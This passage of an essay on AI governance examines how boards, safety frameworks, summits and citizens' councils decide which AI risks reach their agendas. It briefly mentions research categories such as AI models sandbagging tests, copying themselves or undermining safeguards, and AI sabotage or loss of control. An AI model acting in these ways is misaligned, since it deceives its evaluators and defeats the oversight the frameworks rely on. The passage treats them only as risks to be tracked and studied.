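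The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they are likely to ask. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). They are used to large institutions and difficult evidence, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they probably need the company or outside reviewers to point out technical problems. A fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that the prospect of this job influenced him as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid awkward questions. Avoiding them for that reason would be an example of anticipated reaction.

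Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would let the company replace a trust that had gone badly wrong, but it also means the trustees can't press a disagreement indefinitely. They still have some influence over who handles safety on the board. The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

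### How a risk gets onto a company's list

Many safety questions reach directors only if they appear in a frontier safety framework. In this document, a developer lists the severe risks it will test for, sets levels of concern and says what it will do if a model reaches them. The developer regularly tests for the listed risks and reports on them to senior managers. An employee worried about an unlisted risk must first persuade somebody that it deserves attention.

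OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company would not release a model that it rated above "medium" in any of them after adding safeguards. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release, and low for the other three.

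In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Net new means that AI adds to the dangers that already existed. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would also stop separating low from medium risks and concentrate on whether a model reached "high" or "critical".

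Persuasion probably has trouble meeting at least two of the five criteria. If chatbots slightly shifted the views of millions of voters over several months, the effect would not be instantaneous, and researchers would struggle to separate it from the effect of everything else voters hear. But Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI did not explain which criteria the excluded categories had failed, so an outsider can't challenge the decision by producing the missing measurement.

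OpenAI said it would still deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures may work better than a test before release, because investigators can see what people do with a product. But they start after release, and a high persuasion score no longer triggers the framework's safeguards.

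OpenAI also created a middle group of "research categories", which it would study but not yet track. They include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats down to this group from the tracked list. A category can presumably move up to the tracked list once researchers have a convincing threat model and a way to measure it, so the people who decide which measurements to fund also influence the future agenda.

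Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised OpenAI for the revision's clearer categories and its attention to self-replication and evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. This seems to be the most serious criticism, because a new kind of danger is likely to be hard to measure when people first notice it.

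Lawmakers can put a subject back on a company's agenda after the company has removed it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers who sign it must assess. That category covers much of persuasion, which OpenAI had taken off its own list of risks a year before publishing the document.

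Anthropic changed its policy in 2026 too. The third version, from February, dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that a careful developer who stopped alone might let developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage their surroundings, and the automation of research. The research threshold is unusually concrete, since a model can meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

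The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes that it considers other risks important but handles them through its usage policy and its research on social effects, to keep this document focused. Kyle made a similar argument for taking bias out of the British institute's work. The argument is more convincing here because the teams handling the other risks belong to the same company and Anthropic has not closed them. But Anthropic's board and trust receive risk reports on the listed dangers, and the policy doesn't promise them similar reports on other risks.

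### What the comparison of twelve frameworks found

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Their findings on how risks get in are more useful here than the totals:

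- Nine companies watched for only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control or manipulation.
- Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining why they left risks out.
- No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to find kinds of risk nobody had listed.
- None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

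OpenAI's first framework included a process for adding risks to its list, with a team for identifying new categories of risk "as they emerge". The company later dropped this process as well as one of the listed categories. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review decisions. The next version replaced them with an unspecified "appropriate governance function", which made it harder to see how a risk would be added to the company's list.

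The scores measure documents, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. They also depend on judgment. Cohere apparently got little credit for explaining that it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because research on them was immature. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. These limitations don't affect the simpler finding that most companies published a list of risks without explaining what they had left out.

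### Naver's gate

Naver, a South Korean internet company, used to describe openly how it chose which AI risks to raise with its board. Under its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), the Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss potential risks. A risk management working group had the task "to determine which of these issues to raise to the board", and the board or its risk committee made the final decision.

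Suppose the center identified ten problems in a year and the working group referred only two to the board. The board might order strong measures on both, and a reader of its minutes would see a demanding board that acted on every risk, because the minutes would not mention the other eight problems. If members of the working group wanted to launch a product and expected the board to delay it, their safest course would be to keep the question from reaching the board, as in the gatekeeping models.

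Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 percent for board oversight, level with OpenAI and far ahead of most companies, because its board had the final say. They gave the company only 10 percent for reporting risks to the board and senior managers. The low score is the better guide to the board's power, since directors can't act on problems they never hear about.

Some filtering is unavoidable because directors meet only a few times a year and most of engineers' concerns are too small or too technical for them. The filtering would be much less troubling if directors received a list with one line for each item the working group had held back and could request any of them. Naver's document does not provide for this, though the company may have done it in practice. Without the group's records, outsiders cannot tell whether it ever withheld anything important.

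Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which replaced the old document in July, no longer contains the sentence about choosing issues for the board. Service teams carry out the rules, a safety center and the working group manage and support them, and the board oversees them and makes decisions. The document doesn't explain how a matter gets from the safety center and working group to the board, so issues may still be screened before the board sees them.

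The list of risks changed more clearly. The 2024 framework covered misuse and loss of control, defined as AI severely disempowering the human species. The new one builds on the misuse category and aims to protect life, physical safety and economic value and to prevent unjust discrimination, but it doesn't name loss of control. Naver explains that its business has moved from a single language model to many services that combine several models, and that a new Korean law on AI took effect in January 2026. The new list does suit a service like a shopping assistant, which is more likely to discriminate than to disempower humanity. Naver's change is roughly the opposite of the British institute's, which dropped bias and kept loss of control.

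### Confidentiality, responsibility and what staff could not raise

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could help someone build one, and Anthropic removes information about its training methods and partners from its public risk reports. These reasons justify keeping the contents of a discussion secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding whether it took place. Kolter could have given the number of releases his committee had delayed without describing any of the models.

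Companies also point out that they are responsible for their decisions. OpenAI wrote of its well-being council that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". Directors have legal duties to the company and can be sued, while outside advisers usually can't be. It therefore makes sense for directors to have the last word, but that isn't a reason to tell advisers about a product only after the chief executive has announced it.

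Some of the most direct evidence against the companies comes from their staff. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had told its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying "sensitive topics", including face analysis and the categorization of people by race, gender or political affiliation. That December Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research.

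According to WIRED, Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, complained in a parting message to colleagues that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company as well as do rigorous research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied internally that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Each of these accounts comes from one side of a dispute. But the Google policy is better evidence of agenda control than a quarrel over one paper, because it was a written rule that applied before researchers began their work.

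In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing many concerns to anyone except the companies. Reporting directly to the board would bypass a filter like Naver's, because no manager could decide that an issue was too small to pass on.

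Anthropic already had part of this. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff could anonymously report violations to the executive in charge of the policy, and reports about that executive could go to a director. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But the internal channel was for breaches of the policy, so an employee worried about a harm the policy didn't cover would have had no breach to report.

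## When setting the agenda is legitimate, and who should do it

No board, summit or safety institute can consider everything, so leaving a subject out isn't wrong in itself. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, argues that it can even be more democratic to keep some issues off the agenda, because officials then have time for others that matter more to the public. Carpenter suggests three tests of an agenda:

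1. How far is it from the one people want? This includes minorities whose rights or interests are at risk, as well as the majority.
2. Do people have an equal chance of getting an item onto it, and can those it leaves out contest it?
3. Is the gap between the two agendas temporary or lasting?

The pause on new AI proposals at CEN and CENELEC does fairly well on the third test, because it should end once the requested standards have been through public enquiry. The AI Act's exclusion of national security does worse because it has no end date. A summit whose host alone picks the themes almost inevitably fails the second test.

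### Control by the people a decision binds

Critics attacked Robert Dahl's early work for neglecting agendas. He later made control of the agenda one of his five criteria for a democratic process. In a passage of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that Carpenter quotes, Dahl wrote that only the demos, the whole body of citizens, should decide how questions reach the agenda. The other four criteria are inclusion, effective participation, equal votes at the decisive stage, and a real chance for citizens to understand the issues. A country could meet those four and still let a general or a king decide what its citizens vote on.

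Dahl allowed citizens to delegate control of the agenda, as long as they could take it back. A parliament that lets a minister write a safety institute's mandate can therefore meet his criterion if it keeps the power to change the mandate later.

The main objection is that many AI forums have no demos. A summit brings together governments that answer to different citizens, or to none, and its declaration is not legally binding. Read literally, Dahl's criterion would give no one a claim to control the summit's program, even though a summit can influence the laws governments later pass.

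Elections also give minorities only weak protection. Carpenter points out that Southern members of the US Congress used the Senate and the committees to keep slavery, and later racial equality, off the agenda for long periods. Lobbyists can also keep issues off the agenda by taking up legislators' time, even if they never change a vote.

### A say for everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, whether or not it binds them. This suits AI better in one respect, because it gives a claim to a Kenyan who loses a job because of software made in California, even though that person can't vote for the politicians who regulate its developer.

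The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision is circular, because who is affected depends on what the body decides, which depends partly on its agenda. Suppose a summit wants affected people to help choose its topics. If it discusses exports of computer chips, they include people in countries that can't buy enough chips. If it discusses companion chatbots, they include teenagers. The organizers can't tell whom to invite until they know the topics, but they want the participants to choose the topics. Goodin concluded that a consistent version of the principle would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean nearly everyone on earth.

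A weaker version seems more workable. It would give affected people the right to raise a subject and get an answer, but not necessarily a vote. This avoids most of the circularity, since people can explain how a subject affects them when they raise it.

### The case for a narrow scope

Some forums work better because they exclude most topics from discussion. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that a clear scope avoids duplication, attracts participants and makes progress easier. They attribute part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, to its clear scope. Governments could agree to cut a few chemicals without first settling their differences over energy or air pollution.

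The Montreal Protocol had other advantages that AI negotiators lack. Its drafters could name the chemicals, a small number of companies made them, and substitutes were on the way. Its scope was also easier to widen than the comparison suggests. The original text controlled eight chemicals, and governments have since added dozens more, including some in 2016 that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. The treaty is therefore a good argument for starting with a narrow agenda, provided there is a regular way to add to it.

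Expertise is another reason to keep the scope narrow. But a biologist who can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen has no special knowledge of whether that danger matters more than wrongful cuts to welfare benefits. Carpenter notes that leaving a field to experts restricts the agenda, even when there are good scientific or ethical reasons to leave it to them.

A short agenda also saves time, which matters when new models appear every few months. But the saving mainly benefits people whose subject is already on the list, so the others can reasonably ask for a date when it will reopen.

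### Four ways to plan a summit

Velasco and colleagues, who wrote before the Paris summit, compare four ways of setting the agenda.

| Model | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led | The host chooses the topics and intended results | One government is clearly responsible | Topics shift from year to year, and earlier work can lapse |
| Parallel workstreams | Business, civil society and other groups run their own tracks beside the governments' | More kinds of people contribute, and specialists can keep working between summits | The tracks cost a lot and may ignore one another |
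| Coordinated succession | Three successive hosts agree on an 18-month framework | Participants know what is coming | The largest of the three may dominate |
| Steering committee | An international group sets priorities across several summits | Members can pursue long-term goals | Members may disagree, or one interest may capture the committee |

One recommendation is to combine shared planning with host control. The previous, current and next hosts would work together on a roadmap covering several years, which a committee would update. This would make it harder for a host to drop a subject quietly. France, for example, would have had to argue with its partners before dropping the Seoul summit's thresholds for severe risk. But hosts would keep the final say over their own summit's results, so France might still have produced the same statement.

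There is little evidence on whether any of this works for AI summits. The Paris summit had workstreams, whose influence varied. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, has used a steering committee, and Velasco and colleagues warn that such committees achieve little if the members from outside government are there for show. Nobody has tested coordinated succession at the summits. In April 2026, more than a year after the proposal, Hickok and colleagues were still complaining that the series had no multi-year agenda.

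### Who would gain from two tracks

Velasco and colleagues also want to split the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones of the day. Its member countries would set the agenda, and leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only countries can be members. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society more widely. More countries would attend, and the host would set the agenda.

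Countries could qualify for Track 1 through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulations. The provisional list has 15 countries and the EU. Six of the 16 places go to the EU and its member states, and none to Africa or Latin America. Kenya is not on the list, although it belongs to the international network of safety institutes.

The hosting rules would sharpen the division. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host a summit, and they would also choose the winner, so a country outside the core group could never set the agenda, even for Track 2. Hosting is supposed to rotate between regions where feasible, but the provisional list includes no African or Latin American countries. It also omits Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit.

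Velasco and colleagues give several reasons for this design. No other forum focuses on the most capable systems. A small group can reach agreement more easily, and countries with fewer resources already take part in global bodies that handle broader AI questions. Companies have to be included because they build the systems and would have to carry out much of what governments want. They concede that the group may look exclusive, that fair criteria are hard to define, and that separating advanced AI from the rest may be artificial.

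Two of the 30 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would presumably be in Track 1. Another, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. The others include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, researchers at Chinese institutes and a member of the Future of Life Institute. The paper says that not every author agrees with every recommendation. None of the institutions the authors list is headquartered in Africa, Latin America or India. These affiliations may help to explain why a core group seemed natural to most people in the discussion, though they don't refute the reasons given for one.

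The plan would strengthen governments that already have a large AI industry, the companies they invite, and anyone who wants frontier risk to remain the main focus. Even as observers, companies would hear the arguments early and could influence them. The description of Track 1 offers unions and rights groups no comparable role. People who work on present harms could raise them in Track 2, but the paper advises governments to focus their political efforts on Track 1 if they want to sign declarations.

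A core group may still be right for a few questions, such as how to test whether a model could help with weapons. The case for letting the same group choose all future hosts is much weaker, because a country doesn't need an advanced AI industry to host a summit well.

### Invited to speak, but not to choose the subject

Campaigners object that summit organizers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions, which Hickok and colleagues call a "participation paradox". *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025) reports on a workshop in Geneva where participants discussed the same problem for governments. Countries without enough computing power or research money find it hard to influence a discussion even when they attend. Ministries of health, education and agriculture are often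 missing from global talks, although AI's most tangible effects are in their fields.

Hickok and colleagues want future summits to put governments, companies and civil society in the same working sessions and to give priority to "a bottom-up civil society agenda". This would help with the problem of rank that campaigners had in New Delhi. But nobody elected the campaigners, and groups with travel budgets would have an advantage. Civil society also includes groups with different priorities, such as unions and groups that fear human extinction, so letting it set the agenda would shift the dispute over priorities to those groups.

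### A right to propose, and a right to an answer

A more modest reform would let outsiders put an item on the agenda without giving them control over the rest. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter loses much of its power once others can make proposals too.

Petitioning is the oldest form of this right. Carpenter describes how opponents of slavery in Britain, the British West Indies and the United States petitioned legislatures to take up a subject that many people thought legislatures could not or should not address. The Republican Party of the 1850s formed around questions that these campaigns had raised and the older parties had excluded. Petitions helped change the agenda, but this took decades, and abolition in the United States also required a war.

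A right to propose has little effect if the body has no duty to consider the proposal. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives had a rule that set aside antislavery petitions without discussion. A summit could avoid this by promising a session or a written refusal for any subject that, for example, five governments support.

People can also misuse the right to add a subject to the agenda. In an example from Riker that Carpenter retells, Senator Chauncey Depew attached federal enforcement of voting rights to a proposed constitutional amendment on the popular election of senators. Southern senators would not accept the combination, and the amendment lost momentum. Riker thought Depew wanted to stop the amendment, but if Depew sincerely cared about black voters, he widened the agenda. A forum can limit this tactic by letting members add a subject but not tie it to another member's.

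A written refusal is useful even if it doesn't change the decision, because critics can check the reasons. Peter Kyle's letter on bias, for example, named other programs, so anyone could find out that one of them soon closed. The work on bias still didn't return to the institute. A duty to give reasons also doesn't help with a subject that everyone is afraid to mention, because it applies only to subjects somebody has raised.

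### East Belgium's citizens' council

In East Belgium, home of the country's German-speaking community, people drawn by lot choose the topics for citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament set up the system in 2019. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members picks a topic and convenes a new assembly to work on it. According to BRF's *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*, about 30 residents took part in the eighth assembly, on spatial planning, which opened in September 2026.

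In East Belgium's Citizens' Dialogue, residents, the government, a parliamentary group or any two council members can propose topics (Mehr Demokratie, *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*). Residents originally needed 100 signatures, but parliament dropped the requirement because they rarely got that many (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025, *The Ostbelgien Model*). An AI forum that gives the public a similar right should probably set a low threshold.

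The council's scope is also limited. In its *Themenaufruf* (call for topics), the Permanenter Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien asks for problems that fall within the region's powers and have several possible solutions. It rules out yes-or-no questions, so a resident couldn't propose "Should we ban face recognition?"

The assemblies' recommendations don't bind parliament, but politicians must respond to each one and later report on what they did. *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, classifies the responses to the first two assemblies.

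| Politicians' response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| "Exists already" | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Some of the major changes altered the purpose of the proposal. To attract more people to nursing, the first assembly wanted several kinds of training that students could easily switch between. Politicians feared that this would lower quality, and said they couldn't act without Belgium's other language communities. They instead offered easier entry for students who already had a basic qualification in care. Gebauer and colleagues also found that some of the proposals with full support matched reforms already under way, so politicians might have made them without an assembly.

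This makes the larger totals hard to interpret. Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for more direct democracy, says parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. They include councils of relatives in care homes and scholarships for nursing students. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) also cites a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025. A citizens' assembly had proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one.

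These examples are fairly good evidence that the assemblies affected policy. They are weaker evidence of a power to choose topics, since a regional parliament would probably have discussed care, schools and housing anyway. Integration of immigrants may be a better test. Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration* reports that the council chose this topic in January 2023 from a proposal by the public. In the later parliamentary debate, a speaker quoted by BRF predicted that the assembly and the council would keep the subject from disappearing again. To know whether they had this effect, a researcher would have to compare East Belgium's parliament with a similar one that has no such council.

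Parliament has since taken back a little control. Velghe and colleagues write that at least one topic must now come from parliament's bureau, where all the parties are represented. Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster, reported that the council could choose from three proposals. That gives the council more choice than a single proposal would, though politicians write all three. Velghe and colleagues see a possible benefit, because citizens could advise on laws before politicians have drafted them. They also recommend watching how much control parliament acquires. Residents can still suggest topics for the 2027 assembly and vote on them until December 18, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*.

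A government could set up a similar council to choose one subject a year for its AI safety institute. The council might deal with anticipated reaction better than the other remedies, because members drawn by lot don't need an AI company's goodwill to get their next grant. But Velghe and colleagues found that formal rules can make citizens think they have to stay strictly within set boundaries. A council that accepted the institute's mandate as its own limit could do nothing about a subject the minister had already excluded, so the government would have to let it question the mandate too.

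### Auditing what nobody discusses

All these remedies depend on somebody thinking of the missing subject. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) recommends that standards developers also check regularly for subjects they are not discussing, because whatever they ignore becomes a default in the finished system.

Wang and Zhang studied two communities that write technical rules for how AI agents from different organizations find and work with one another. One is developing ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can join the discussion, and the draft advances by rough consensus without formal votes. The other works on A2A, which Google started and donated to the Linux Foundation in 2025. Eight company representatives now have the final say over A2A. Wang and Zhang collected 4,323 public comments and other records, 142 of them from ERC-8004,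 and used a language model to sort them by theme.

About 34.5 percent of the ERC-8004 records concerned trust and security, compared with 4 percent of the A2A records. The A2A community spent more of its effort on documentation and software tools. Letting anyone join had not made participation more equal. On a scale where 0 means everyone has the same number of links to other participants and 1 means a tiny group has them all, ERC-8004 scored 0.80 and A2A 0.78.

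Wang and Zhang attribute the difference in themes to the form of governance. The difference could also come from the work itself, since A2A's developers maintain working software that needs documentation, while ERC-8004 was still a draft. The percentages are also a little misleading, because A2A's company-led community discussed trust and security more in total, with roughly 167 records compared to 49 for ERC-8004. Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the ERC-8004 sample is small and that they couldn't see A2A's private meetings.

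Their method can find a subject that one community discusses and the other ignores. For example, nobody in the ERC-8004 records discussed how to transport data between agents. But the method takes its themes from what people wrote, so it can't find a subject that neither community mentioned. The researchers also didn't test whether an audit changes what a community does.

An auditor looking for those subjects would need a list from outside sources, such as complaints to regulators, accident reports or the agendas of similar bodies. A safety institute could publish the ten most common complaints about AI that it had not studied that year, with a sentence explaining each omission. This could expose subjects that the institute had simply neglected and others that staff were afraid to propose, though the director would not have to act on the list. The choice of sources would also matter, because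 an auditor who counted only complaints to AI regulators would miss people in countries without such a regulator.
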